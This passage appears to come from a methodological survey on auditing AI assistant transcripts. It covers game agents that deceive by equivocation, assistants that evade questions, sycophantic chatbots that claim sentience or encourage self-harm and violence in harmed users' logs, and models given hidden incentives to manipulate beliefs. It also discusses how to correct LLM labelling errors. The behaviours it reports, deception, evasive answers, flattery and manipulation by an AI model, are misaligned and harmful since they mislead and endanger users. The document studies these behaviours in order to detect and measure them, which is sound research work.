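Milkowski and Weninger also had Gemini classify deceptive utterances. It labelled 91.2% of them equivocation, meaning vague or noncommittal language that misleads while remaining technically true. Another 2.2% were labelled falsification and 0.7% concealment, and the rest were missing or impossible to classify. These labels were more consistent, with 87.2% identical across three runs. The agents seem to have misled each other mostly by being vague.

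That result also needs caution. One example labeled equivocation, "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened," is a lie if the speaker committed the murder. The figures also include utterances by crewmates, who had no murder to hide, so some of what was labeled equivocation may be ordinary vagueness. Concealment is probably undercounted, because an impostor who never mentions the killing leaves no sentence to label.

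Equivocation was more common in games with more ejections (a correlation of about 0.56). The researchers interpret this as a response to suspicion, but games with more ejections also tend to have more discussions, and therefore more talk of every kind. None of the three forms of deception reliably predicted who won.

### Answering an easier question

The hardest evasion to catch is a long, helpful answer to a different question. The traveller asks whether she will get her full $900 back, and the assistant replies, "Cancelling is easy. Open My Trips, choose your booking and select Cancel. We send refunds to the card you paid with, usually within ten days, and we'll email you when the money is on its way." The assistant explains how to cancel and how refunds arrive, but not how much she will get back. Even if every sentence is true, she may wrongly conclude that she will get the full amount.

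Dialogue act labels would mark the reply as instructions and information, as they would a good answer. A search for shared words wouldn't catch the evasion either, because the reply is full of words about refunds. Clayman describes the same technique in an interview with the union leader Arthur Scargill. When the interviewer asked for the difference between his Marxism and a rival's Communism, Scargill began, "The difference is", then complained that the press kept calling him a Marxist. He repeated the interviewer's word but used it to make a different comparison.

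Speakers can also change the question before answering it. In the 1988 vice-presidential debate, a journalist asked Dan Quayle what he would do first if he had to take over as president. Quayle briefly mentioned saying a prayer and calling a meeting, then said the question was really about his qualifications and discussed those instead. Smaller changes are harder to notice. When an interviewer asked whether American troops had been exposed to chemical weapons in the Gulf War, a defence official repeatedly denied "widespread" exposure. An assistant could similarly tell the traveller, "We never charge flexible-fare customers to cancel," when she has a standard fare.

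To catch these replies, an annotator should write down what would count as an answer before reading the reply. For the traveller, an answer would be a yes, a no, an amount, or a condition she can check. The annotator also needs the earlier messages, since the assistant may already have told the traveller that her fare is fully refundable.

Some answers depend on background knowledge. The QEvasion paper gives the example of someone who is asked whether the Federal Reserve made the right move and replies that Bernanke is doing a great job. An annotator who didn't know that Ben Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve would think the speaker had changed the subject. Similarly, "You have a Saver fare" answers the traveller only if she knows that Saver fares are non-refundable.

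Finally, the annotator needs to know what information the assistant had when it answered. An auditor with access to the assistant can replay the conversation and then ask, "Yes or no, will I get all $900 back?" If the assistant now says "No, you'd get $450," and the booking terms confirm it, the auditor can check the original tool log to see whether the assistant had already read those terms when it explained how to cancel.

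## Labelling long transcripts with a language model

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label 391,562 messages. At one message a minute, a person would need more than three years of full-time work to read them all. The messages came from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using a chatbot, or whose families reported it. The model applied the researchers' codebook to every message, and the researchers checked a sample of its labels. An auditor could copy much of this procedure, but the model's mistakes make some of the resulting counts unreliable.

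### From a chat log to a set of labels

Before labelling a transcript, an auditor has to decide which messages to include. ChatGPT exports each conversation as a branching tree, because users can edit an earlier message or ask for a new reply. Moore and colleagues kept the branch the user ended on, or the longest one if the export didn't identify it. An audit of sycophancy might need the other branches too, because if a user dislikes an honest reply and asks for another, this method discards the honest one. The researchers also left out hidden messages, such as instructions to the chatbot, although these can influence the replies users see.

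The next decision is how to split the text. Moore and colleagues labelled whole messages instead of functional segments. This avoids disputes over segment boundaries, but a message with one compliment counts the same as a message with ten. The model judged each label separately, so a message could have several labels. It also had to copy out the shortest quotations supporting each answer, which helps a person checking the label find the relevant words.

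The model received the three messages before the one it was labelling. Suppose an assistant tells a hobbyist who is designing a wind turbine, "You were right about the blades." The three earlier messages will probably show what he said about the blades, but they won't show that the assistant called them unsafe forty messages earlier. The auditor would have to supply that statement separately.

Extra context can also cause mistakes. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), a study of how people use the chatbot, had GPT-4o label the personal information users disclosed. GPT-4o saw only the users' messages, so that it couldn't count something the chatbot had written as a disclosure. Labelling who was steering a conversation, however, required seeing how the user responded to the chatbot's suggestions.

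Moore and colleagues wrote their codebook after reading samples of the logs. They cut it from 53 labels to 28 over three rounds. In each round, they compared their own labels with the model's and rewrote definitions that caused disagreement. Each definition lists what to include and exclude, with up to 12 examples. For instance, "grand significance" covers claims that the user or his ideas have historical, cosmic or spiritual importance, but not ordinary compliments. It would include "This turbine will begin a new age for humanity" but not "This is a clever turbine".

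A model and a person may disagree on a label because of a problem in the codebook. *Wiki-Talkie* (2026) tested an LLM annotator on discussions between Wikipedia editors that two trained people had already labelled. One of the researchers then reviewed 20 disagreements for each label and preferred the model's answer in more than half of them. The researchers suspect that their prompt explained the labels differently from the original guidelines, which may also have been imprecise. One team member's judgement is weak evidence that the model was right, but the result is a good reason for auditors to read the disagreements as well as count them.

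Moore and colleagues' prompt requires an explanation first, then the quotations, then a score from 0 to 10. Since a language model writes its answer in order, it has to give its reasons before the score. *The Behavior Gap* (2025) reports that asking for reasons made an LLM annotator more accurate at labelling ISO dialogue acts. That prompt also included definitions and examples, and the researchers checked the results against the DialogBank.

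A cut-off then turns each score into a yes or no. Moore and colleagues counted a score of 7 or more as a yes for most labels, and required 9 for the labels about harm and a few others. A higher cut-off produces fewer false alarms but misses more real cases. For rare and serious messages, an auditor could choose a low cut-off and have people read everything the model flags. Like a codebook, the cut-off needs testing on messages that were not used to set it.

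Finally, people have to check the labels. For each of the 28 labels, Moore and colleagues took 10 messages that the model had flagged and 10 chosen at random. Three people labelled each of the 560 items without seeing the model's answers. They agreed with each other at a Fleiss' kappa of 0.61, and the model agreed with the majority at a Cohen's kappa of 0.57. On the random items alone, these figures fall to 0.56 and 0.45. The random items better represent ordinary messages from these logs, while the flagged ones show how often the model's positive labels are right.

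Checking labels can also show that they measure the wrong thing. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) had GPT-4o-mini label whether users had completed their tasks in chatbot conversations. Two people who labelled a sample had low agreement with each other (kappa 0.25), and the model's kappas with them were 0.29 and 0.12. When Hicke and Tomlinson read the conversations labelled "incomplete", they found that many of the users had no particular task, and some had only said "Hi". They therefore treated the label as a rough measure of how concrete the user's task was.

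### What Moore and colleagues found

The 19 logs contain 4,761 conversations. Half of the conversations have 14 messages or fewer, and the longest has 5,067. About half of the users developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a way to travel faster than light, and about half discussed whether the AI was sentient. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o.

Two users account for 48% of the messages. To stop them from dominating the results, Moore and colleagues calculated a rate for each user and averaged the 19 rates. The table gives these averages for seven labels. The next column shows how many of the model's yes labels in the checking sample matched the majority vote of the human annotators.

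| Label | Average share of messages | Model's yeses that people upheld | Kappa among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot praises, encourages or reassures the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 | 0.54 |
| Chatbot ascribes grand significance to the user or the chat | 37.5% | 4 of 13 | 0.17 |
| Chatbot misrepresents its abilities | 36.7% | 5 of 14 | 0.38 |
| Chatbot sums up what the user said | 36.3% | 3 of 9 | 0.74 |
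| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 | 0.79 |
| Chatbot expresses romantic interest | 9.1% | 11 of 12 | 0.60 |
| User shows delusional thinking | 15.5% | 8 of 12 | 0.53 |

The rate for grand significance is one of the study's most striking results, but it depends on one of the least reliable labels. Three people checked each of 20 messages for this label, and all three never agreed that a message fitted it. The labels for claimed sentience and romantic interest were much more reliable.

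Moore and colleagues put the overall share of sycophantic chatbot messages at more than 80% in their introduction, but at more than 70% in the caption of the chart the introduction cites. Both figures count praise and reassurance, deserved or not, as well as messages that only sum up what the user said, so neither measures only agreement or praise beyond what is warranted.

**Conversation length.** Messages that expressed romantic interest, whether from the user or the chatbot, had more than twice as many messages after them as other messages did. To estimate this, the researchers fitted a regression for each label:

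log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (1 if the message has the label, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (fraction of the conversation completed)

The exponential of β₁ is the ratio of the remaining length after messages with the label to the remaining length after messages without it. At a given relative position, however, the remaining length depends only on the conversation's total length. Halfway through, a 20-message conversation has about 10 messages left, and a 200-message conversation has about 100. The result therefore shows that romantic messages tend to occur in longer conversations, but it doesn't show that they make conversations longer. Users who like romantic role-play may have long conversations anyway. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that these messages could either promote heavy use or result from it.

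The study also reports that after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to do so within the next three messages. A chart caption calls this factor an odds ratio, and it cannot be a ratio of probabilities. Chatbots expressed romantic interest in 45,086 messages, between a fifth and a quarter of all chatbot messages. The researchers calculate the chance of at least one such message among three as 1 − (1 − p)³, where p is that share, which gives a little over 50%. Multiplying that by 7.4 would give a probability far above 100%. An odds ratio of 7.4 would instead raise it to about 90%, making the chatbot less than twice as likely to express romantic interest.

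The formula treats messages as independent, but romantic messages cluster in certain conversations. The researchers expect this to make the baseline too high and so understate the difference. But the comparison also mixes users who engaged in romantic role-play with users who rarely did, so some of the difference is between people rather than between one moment and the next. The LLM annotator may also increase the difference, because it could see the user's declaration when it labelled the reply.

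**Responses to people in crisis.** The model flagged 81 messages as expressing suicidal thoughts and 133 as expressing violent ones. Two researchers read them all and confirmed 69 of the suicidal messages and 82 of the violent ones. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or mentioned outside help after 56.4% of the suicidal messages, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm after 9.9%. It discouraged violence after 16.7% of the violent messages and encouraged it after 33.3%. One passage of the paper gives 17% for encouragement, probably a mix-up with the discouragement figure.

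People checked some of the chatbot's replies differently from others. In the checking sample, they upheld only 3 of 10 flags for facilitating self-harm and 3 of 10 for facilitating violence, so the study's rates for harmful replies could be much too high. Flags on replies to someone in crisis may be right more often, but the study doesn't test this.

The study has no comparison group, so it can't show whether any of these behaviours is more common in harmful conversations than in ordinary ones. The researchers also excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions, so they were bound to find delusions in the rest. They describe their labels as a way to characterise these conversations, not to pick out delusional ones.

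### How labelling errors change a rate

The 280 random items, which were chosen regardless of whether they had been flagged, show how often the model was wrong. In the table, the label that at least two of the three people chose counts as correct.

| | People said yes | People said no |
|---|---|---|
| Model said yes | 19 | 30 |
| Model said no | 6 | 225 |

The model labelled 49 of the 280 items positive (17.5%), while people labelled only 25 positive (8.9%). The model's labels matched theirs on 87% of all items, but only 39% of its positive labels were correct. It found 19 of the 25 true cases, a sensitivity of 0.76, and correctly labelled 225 of the other 255 items negative, a specificity of 0.88.

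An auditor can use these two rates to correct an observed rate. Each positive label is either a true case the model found or a false alarm, so

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives what *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

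| Observed rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
| 12% | 0.4% |
| 18% | 10% |
| 30% | 28% |
| 33% | 33% |
| 50% | 60% |

At an observed rate of 12%, nearly all the positive labels would be false alarms, because the model would flag almost 12% of messages even if there were no true cases. At 33%, false alarms and missed cases are equal in number, so they cancel out. Above 33%, there are more missed cases than false alarms, so the observed rate is too low.

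Labelling errors can also hide differences between assistants. If an auditor observed flattery in 12% of one version's replies and 18% of another's, the second would seem to flatter 50% more often. After correcting for labelling errors, the rates would be 0.4% and 10%.

These corrected figures are less precise than they look. The sensitivity estimate comes from only 25 true cases, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.57 to 0.89. Across that range, an observed rate of 30% could mean a true rate from 24% to 40%. Uncertainty in specificity matters more at low rates. With a specificity of 0.92 instead of 0.88, an observed rate of 12% would be corrected to about 6%.

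*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how to include this uncertainty. The researchers corrected the rate at which reviews of the same scientific paper made similar points, then recalculated it 10,000 times, each time with a new random sample of papers and new values for the model's error rates. An auditor could similarly sample users rather than individual messages, since messages from one person tend to resemble each other.

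*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction also becomes unstable as sensitivity plus specificity approaches 1. If the sum is 1.05, a one-percentage-point change in the observed rate moves the corrected rate by 20 points.

### Why one correction may not fit every label

The rates of 0.76 and 0.88 are pooled across all 28 labels and don't hold for every label. At a specificity of 0.88, the model would have falsely flagged more than 20,000 messages for suicidal thoughts. It flagged only 81, so its specificity for that label must be far higher.

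For grand significance, the pooled rates err in the other direction, correcting the observed 37.5% to 40%. But people agreed with only 4 of the model's 13 yes labels, and with all 7 of its no labels. If the same proportions held throughout the logs, the true rate would be about 12%, though with only 13 yes labels checked, anything from 5% to 22% is plausible. An auditor who cared about this label would need to check a few hundred messages for it alone.

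Error rates may also differ between sets of messages. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that a correction will be wrong if the content that most affects the overall rate is harder to label than the sample used to measure errors. Long role-play conversations could cause this problem in a chatbot audit, because they contain many messages and the labelling model may mistake a character's words for the chatbot's own. Error rates measured on the 19 harmed users' logs may likewise be wrong for people asking about recipes.

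The judge's sensitivity must also be measured in the same unit as the rate being corrected. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an automatic judge of customer transactions that found only about a fifth of the types of failure people had identified. The researchers note that they could not properly use this figure to correct a rate per message, because finding a type of failure once is different from finding every message in which it occurs. In one set of conversations, the judge reported no failures. We can learn almost nothing about the true rate from a zero reported by such an insensitive judge, and the correction formula can't fix this.

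Another method, PPI++, avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity. It starts with the rate people found in a random sample, then adjusts it by the difference between the model's rates on the full set and on that sample. Suppose people labelled 9% of the sample as flattery, while the model labelled 17% of the sample and 15% of the full set. With full adjustment, the estimate is 9 + (15 − 17), or 7%. The method usually applies only part of the adjustment, choosing the share that makes the estimate most precise.

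Both methods treat the human labels as correct, so a corrected rate estimates what the human labellers would have found if they had read everything. Moore and colleagues reviewed some of the disagreements between the model and the labellers and found mistakes on both sides. The model had marked "Roger that, Commander Data" as a sign of friendship, which they thought was wrong. It had also marked one reply as a summary of the user's question when all three labellers said it wasn't, and they thought the model might be right.

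### Corpora of real assistant conversations

Researchers could look for a comparison group in public collections of conversations with assistants. The most widely used are *WildChat* (2024), *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) and ShareGPT. *ShareChat* (2025) covers more companies' assistants.

| Corpus | Conversations | Why people's chats are in it |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | About 1 million with ChatGPT, from April 2023 to May 2024; a larger release continues to July 2025 | They agreed to share their chats in return for free access |
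| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1 million with 25 models, from April to August 2023 | They tried out or compared models on a public website |
| ShareGPT | Smaller, with ChatGPT | They chose to share particular conversations |
| ShareChat | About 142,000 in one analysis, 72% of them with ChatGPT and the rest with Claude, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity | They had made the conversations public |

None of these collections is a random sample of users. Ai2, the institute behind WildChat, says its chatbot mainly attracted developers and other people connected with IT. The chatbot was hosted on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Users didn't have to register, which may have encouraged them to discuss things they would have avoided elsewhere.

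Hicke and Tomlinson compared WildChat with conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that WildChat's users resembled Copilot's most active ones. Many of WildChat's later prompts use identical templates for tasks such as translation, and were apparently sent by software rather than by people. An auditor who included these prompts would underestimate how much the assistant flatters people, because automated requests give it little occasion for praise.

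The users recorded in LMSYS-Chat-1M were often testing the models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) reports that they tended to start with hostile or explicit prompts. ShareGPT and ShareChat have a different bias, because people are more likely to publish a conversation that is funny, impressive or shocking than one about their debts.

Most conversations in the older collections are short. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) reports a median of 2 turns for both WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, compared with 8 in the smaller collection it introduces. Studying slow changes, such as an assistant gradually giving up a correct claim, requires longer conversations. Following one person over several weeks is harder still. WildChat includes hashed IP addresses, but several people can share an address and one person can use many. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*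 (2026) notes that LMSYS-Chat-1M has less information of this kind.

Researchers often remove more conversations before labelling. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) sampled 100,000 English conversations from WildChat after excluding explicit or adversarial ones and those in which the assistant refused immediately. These exclusions were reasonable for a study of failures that users don't notice, but an audit of evasion that used the same sample would undercount open refusals.

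Matching conversations by topic doesn't make these collections equivalent. In *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, Suh and Chang (2026) trained a classifier to identify which of seven collections a conversation came from, using only the user's messages. It was right 53% of the time, compared with 14% by chance. They then matched pairs of collections on topic, purpose, type of follow-up and length, and the classifier still picked the correct collection from each pair 75% to 83% of the time. So if the logs of harmed users differed from WildChat in how often the chatbot praised people, some of the difference could come from how researchers collected the conversations.

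WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareGPT don't come with standard dialogue act labels, such as those from Switchboard, ISO 24617-2 or MIDAS. WildChat has toxicity flags, and LMSYS-Chat-1M has content filter output for each message. Other researchers have added measures of style. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) found that ChatGPT adapted to users' choice of common words, such as pronouns and negations, about twice as strongly as English-speaking users adapted to its choices. *Talking Past the Machine* (Mitiaeva and Xiao, 2026) counted 32 markers of politeness, such as hedges and apologies, in 15,881 longer conversations. These counts don't distinguish an apology that introduces a correction from an apology that withdraws one.

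*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to labelling dialogue acts. It used GPT-4o-mini to label samples from WildChat and Bing Chat for how users and assistants established that they understood each other. Three of the researchers labelled 10 conversations from each collection and reached an average kappa of 0.71, but only after discussing their disagreements and labelling again. The model's average F1 against their final labels was 0.75.

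Users corrected the assistant in 18% of their messages and rephrased a request in 5%. Assistants asked for clarification in only 2% of their messages and gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45%. The chance that a WildChat user would correct or rephrase something rose from 12% to 30% if the user had just done so.

Those labels could help an auditor find places where a user objected. They are less useful for classifying the assistant's replies, because answering a question, agreeing, disagreeing and apologising all count as a "next turn", the expected response to what came before. A reply that drops a correct claim could therefore get the same label as one that defends it.

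### What users ask for

Labels for the user's messages can show an auditor where to look. *Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions* (Shelby, Diaz and Prabhakaran, 2025) presents TUNA, a taxonomy developed from 1,193 conversations in WildChat and ShareGPT. It has 57 types of request, grouped into 14 strategies and six broad modes. The researchers decided against a scheme such as DAMSL because it can label a message as a question without showing whether the user wants a fact, a summary or some code.

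The table applies the six modes to the hobbyist with the wind turbine. The last column lists what an auditor might examine in the reply.

| TUNA mode | What the hobbyist might do | What to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | Ask how much power a typical home uses | Whether the reply gives the amount |
| Information processing and synthesis | Ask for a judgment of his design | Whether any praise is warranted |
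| Procedural guidance and execution | Ask whether he could build it himself | Whether the reply mentions the dangers |
| Content creation and transformation | Ask for a letter to investors | Whether the letter exaggerates what the turbine can do |
| Social interaction | Say that he feels discouraged | Whether comfort replaces honest advice |
| Meta-conversation | Tell the assistant to stop agreeing with him | Whether its later replies change |

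Sorting messages this way would make comparisons between assistants fairer. Praise is more common when people ask for an opinion of their work than when they ask to convert miles to kilometres. An assistant that gets more requests for opinions could therefore have a higher overall rate of praise than another, even if it flatters no more.

TUNA describes what users visibly do, not why they do it. Like StudyChat's labels, it doesn't cover the assistant's replies, so an auditor would need a second taxonomy for those.

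TUNA's reliability is also unknown. In the final test, one researcher labelled 1,247 user messages and found a category for every one, but the taxonomy includes a category for messages nobody can interpret, which makes full coverage easier to achieve. Shelby and colleagues did not calculate agreement between annotators, and they warn that some boundaries are subjective, such as that between asking for an example and asking for a piece of creative writing. They also did not build an automatic classifier, so an auditor who wanted to apply TUNA to a million messages would have to write the prompts and measure the errors from scratch.

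## Whether act patterns predict harm

A woman quarrels with her brother over their mother's care and discusses it with an assistant every evening for a week. An auditor labels the transcripts and finds that the assistant took her side in nearly every reply. A month later, she still hasn't called her brother. If most users whose assistants took their side stopped speaking to someone, and few other users did, the auditor could use the labels to identify conversations likely to leave people worse off.

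### What counts as prediction

To show that act patterns predict harm, the auditor has to measure the outcome separately from the labels. If one annotator marks how often the assistant agreed and then decides from the same transcript whether the conversation was harmful, the two judgments will match partly because the same person made both. A call to the brother is a better outcome to measure, because someone who has never seen the labels can record it.

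The auditor also has to test the prediction on conversations that weren't used to build it. Someone who tries 50 useless labels at the usual 5% threshold should expect two or three to look significant by chance. Researchers guard against this by setting some conversations aside for the test, or by repeating the study with new people.

A prediction that passes both tests still doesn't show that the acts caused the harm. People who are already furious may draw more agreement from an assistant and also be less likely to call. The auditor could use the labels to decide which conversations to read, but would need an experiment to find out whether changing the assistant would help.

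Labels can be turned into predictors in several ways.

| Predictor | What the auditor calculates | In the week about the brother |
|---|---|---|
| Count | How often an act occurs | The assistant agrees with her in 80% of its replies |
| Sequence | Which act follows which | It agrees with her just after she says that she may have been unfair |
| Change over time | How a rate differs between early and late messages | It mentions her brother's side in half its replies on Monday and in none by Sunday |

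A count alone discards the order of the acts, as it did with the Switchboard tags. Conversation length, which Moore and colleagues related to labels such as romantic interest, is not a good measure of harm, because people also talk for hours about things that help them.

### Forecasting hostility between people

The clearest success at predicting harm in new conversations comes from research on online arguments. *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting* tests whether models can forecast which civil discussions will turn hostile. The researchers used 4,188 discussions between Wikipedia editors, 19,578 from a debating forum on Reddit, and 898 from the software site GitHub. Most of the evidence of hostility came from people not involved in the speech act labeling. Crowdworkers had marked personal attacks on Wikipedia, and moderators had removed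 rude comments on Reddit or locked heated threads on GitHub.

The researchers gave the models only the messages before the hostile one and tested them on a held-out fifth of the discussions. On Wikipedia and Reddit, each hostile discussion was paired with a civil one from the same page or post, so a model couldn't succeed just by learning which topics make people angry.

A large language model labelled every sentence in the training discussions with acts such as disagreeing and criticising. A smaller model then learned to recognise those acts and to forecast hostility. During the test, it received only the text, without the labels. Another version based its forecast mainly on the sequence of acts it detected.

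The table shows how well each model ranked hostile discussions above civil ones, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. A random ranking would score 50 on Wikipedia and Reddit and about 23 on GitHub, where fewer discussions turn hostile. Each figure is an average over training sets of different sizes.

| Trained on | Tested on | Plain text model | Same design as the next column, without acts | Text, with acts in training | Mainly acts |
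|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | GitHub | 57.2 | 58.5 | 66.8 | 54.8 |
| Wikipedia | Wikipedia | 64.1 | 65.4 | 66.9 | 62.8 |
| Reddit | Reddit | 66.7 | 66.9 | 67.9 | 65.0 |
| Reddit | GitHub | 42.9 | 41.9 | 48.4 | 53.1 |
| Wikipedia | GitHub | 41.6 | 41.2 | 54.2 | 56.6 |
| Reddit | Wikipedia | 65.9 | 66.4 | 67.1 | 65.3 |

Training with acts helped most when examples were scarce. It added 8.3 points on GitHub, which had 538 training discussions, but only 1.0 on Reddit. With all 11,802 Reddit training discussions, the plain text model was slightly better. The model that relied mainly on acts did worse than plain text on the site it was trained on, but transferred best to GitHub, where people use a different vocabulary. Acts therefore seem to capture something general about how arguments go wrong, which a text model can also learn from enough examples. This is encouraging for auditors of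 assistants, who will rarely have thousands of conversations with known outcomes.

The size of the GitHub gain is uncertain because the test set has only about 180 discussions, about 42 of them hostile. Part of the gain may also come from labels that reflect tone. The researchers instructed the labelling model to identify the act a listener would perceive, so a sarcastic "Yeah, you're right" could be labelled as disagreeing and criticising. Such labels already include a judgment that the conversation is becoming unfriendly.

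All of these discussions are also between people. Hostility usually builds through criticism and sarcasm, and a moderator can see it in the thread. But the conversation about the brother may stay warm all week, and any harm happens after it ends.

### Users' acts and their later performance

Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, measured how well participants solved board game puzzles alone after solving a similar one with help from GPT-5.5. The researchers gave the assistant the best next move each time so that differences in the quality of its advice would not affect the results. Three language models labelled participants' messages with dialogue acts adapted from research on tutoring.

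In the first study, 139 people played Connect Four. Those who did well alone had more often thought aloud, with messages like "I'm thinking 5, it sets up nicely for future opportunities." They also included some of their own reasoning in 8.6% of their requests for a move, compared with 1.4% for the weaker players.

The researchers then tested two acts, thinking aloud and asking for the solution, on 111 new people who played Othello. The share of a player's messages with thinking aloud correlated at 0.36 with their later score, and the share asking for a solution correlated at −0.22. This is a replication with new players, a different game and acts chosen in advance, but the researchers didn't build a model in one study and use it to forecast scores in the other. The correlations are also modest, accounting for about 13% and 5% of the variation in how players ranked.

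While the assistant was available, asking for solutions had the opposite relationship with success (a correlation of 0.38). One player's messages were "where?!" followed by "now?" four times. This player narrowly won the assisted game, with 33 of the 64 discs, but averaged only 24 alone. Another player never asked for a move, lost the assisted game with 19 discs and complained that the assistant was not helpful, but then averaged 36 alone, tying for the best result in the study. An auditor who measured only immediate success or satisfaction would have preferred the first conversation.

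The assistant's acts showed a similar pattern. Players did worse later if the assistant had often named the best move (−0.24) and better if it had often described the state of the board (0.23), although the researchers had not planned these tests. But the assistant's odds of naming the move were about 13 times higher when the player had asked for a solution. In a separate test, when the researchers reworded players' messages as direct requests, the assistant gave more direct answers. A count of the assistant's acts would therefore partly measure what users had asked it to do.

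The study is weaker evidence about harm. Another 100 people played every puzzle without AI, and on the later puzzles they scored about the same as those who had used the assistant. Players who had thought aloud in at least 40% of their messages did 1.8 discs a game better than the group without AI, but no group did significantly worse than it. Frequent requests for solutions may therefore identify people who learned little from the assistant rather than people it harmed. Li and colleagues warn that thinking aloud may simply be a habit of people who pay close attention. Players' skill before the assistant joined in did not explain the result, but the measures of skill were crude.

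### Manipulation detectors and belief change

The most direct evidence that act patterns don't predict harm comes from *The Hidden Puppet Master* and its dataset, PUPPET. In the study, 1,035 people in the United States and Britain each chose an everyday question and rated a related belief from 0 to 100. They then exchanged 5 to 10 rounds of messages with GPT-4o and rated the belief again. In some conditions, GPT-4o had a hidden incentive, either harmful or benign. For example, a participant who asked about loneliness rated the statement "AI can provide emotional or mental health support" before and after talking to an assistant that might have a hidden incentive to make them dependent on it.

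GPT-4o then scored each complete conversation, using prompts from earlier work on manipulation and persuasion.

| Score for the whole conversation | Correlation with the size of the belief change |
|---|---|
| MentalManip: manipulative or not | −0.02 |
| CLAIM, designed for courtroom manipulation: manipulative or not | 0.04 |
| PersuSafety: any unethical strategy or none | −0.02 |
| Average rating for truthfulness, authenticity and fairness | −0.02 |
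| PersuSafety: overall persuasiveness, from 1 to 5 | 0.14 |

With this many participants, the margin of error is about 0.06 either way, so the yes-or-no detectors' results were at most weakly related to how far people's beliefs moved.

The researchers also gave four models the conversation, the belief statement and the person's first rating, and asked them to predict the second rating. The correlations between predicted and actual change ranged from 0.38 to 0.46. Adding the participant's demographics and personality scores did not consistently help.

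These figures overstate how well direct prediction works. The researchers compared the models' predictions with both the direction and size of each change, but compared the detectors with the size alone. The first rating also gives a model a useful clue, because someone who starts at 95 has much more room to fall than to rise. Comparing these predictions with ones based on the first rating alone would show how much the conversation adds. Even GPT-4o, the best of the four models, had a typical error of 20 points, while guessing the average change for everyone would give an error of about 22.

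A larger study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), also raises doubts about counting manipulative acts. Its 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India either discussed a public policy, an investment or a health supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, or read a set of cards. Some versions of Gemini had instructions to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or false urgency, while others had only a hidden goal and an instruction not to deceive.

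In the policy conversations, 30.3% of Gemini's replies contained a manipulative cue when it had been told to use such cues, compared with 8.8% when it had not. Both versions influenced people more than the cards did on most measures, but the researchers found no significant difference in influence between the two. This is better evidence than PUPPET's against using a simple count of cues to predict harm, because a language model labelled every reply separately and the researchers assigned the instructions at random.

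### What these results leave untested

PUPPET's detectors gave one score to a whole conversation, so they could not represent the number or order of acts. Suppose one assistant mentions a false deadline once and the user ignores it, while another answers every doubt with praise until the user stops raising doubts. A yes-or-no detector could mark both conversations as manipulative, although the second seems more likely to change the user's mind. The results are evidence against using these detectors to predict belief change, but PUPPET did not test sequences of acts or change over time.

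Errors in the labels can also hide a real relationship. In the standard formula from measurement theory,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the label × reliability of the outcome)

If the true correlation is 0.30, the outcome is measured with perfect reliability and the label has a reliability of 0.25, the observed correlation will be 0.15. For the observed correlation to fall to 0.02, the label's reliability would have to be below 0.005, making it almost pure noise. A label could be that noisy. When Smith and colleagues asked a language model to find tactics from the PUPPET taxonomy, it agreed with people barely more often than expected by chance.

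Adding different acts together can also hide a relationship. In Akbulut and colleagues' study, people were less likely to move towards the assistant's position in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, but more likely to do so when the assistant disparaged other people or made users doubt their surroundings. Combining these acts into a total would partly cancel the opposite relationships. The researchers did not correct for testing many combinations, so some of the individual results may be due to chance.

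The order of acts might explain the result for guilt. If the assistant appealed to guilt mainly after a user had refused, it would have used these appeals mostly on people who were already resisting. The appeals could then be associated with smaller changes in belief even if they had some effect. Annotators could check this by recording whether each appeal came before or after a refusal.

Some counts predict changes in belief. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) counted checkable factual claims in 91,000 conversations and found that conditions with more claims were more persuasive. One instruction raised the average for a version of GPT-4o from fewer than 10 claims per conversation to more than 25. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that the number of claims also predicted which human persuaders were more effective.

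Experiments on conspiracy theories support the same conclusion. In *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), people discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with an AI that argued against it. GPT-4o rated the AI's first message in each conversation for 16 persuasive strategies. Belief tended to fall more when the AI used more factual argument, but not when it used more rapport, stories or appeals to empathy. When the researchers told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by 3.8 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 10.9 in the standard version.

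Dialogue act labels can predict belief change if they identify something that changes beliefs. In short conversations, that seems to be information more often than the tactics on lists of manipulation, such as guilt-tripping and false urgency. An auditor who counted only those tactics could miss an assistant that misled people with a long series of selectively chosen facts.

### Whether belief change measures harm

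Costello and colleagues also show why a change in belief is a poor measure of harm. Participants were better off if they stopped believing a false conspiracy theory, but an auditor who treated large changes in belief as harm would flag the most successful conversations first.

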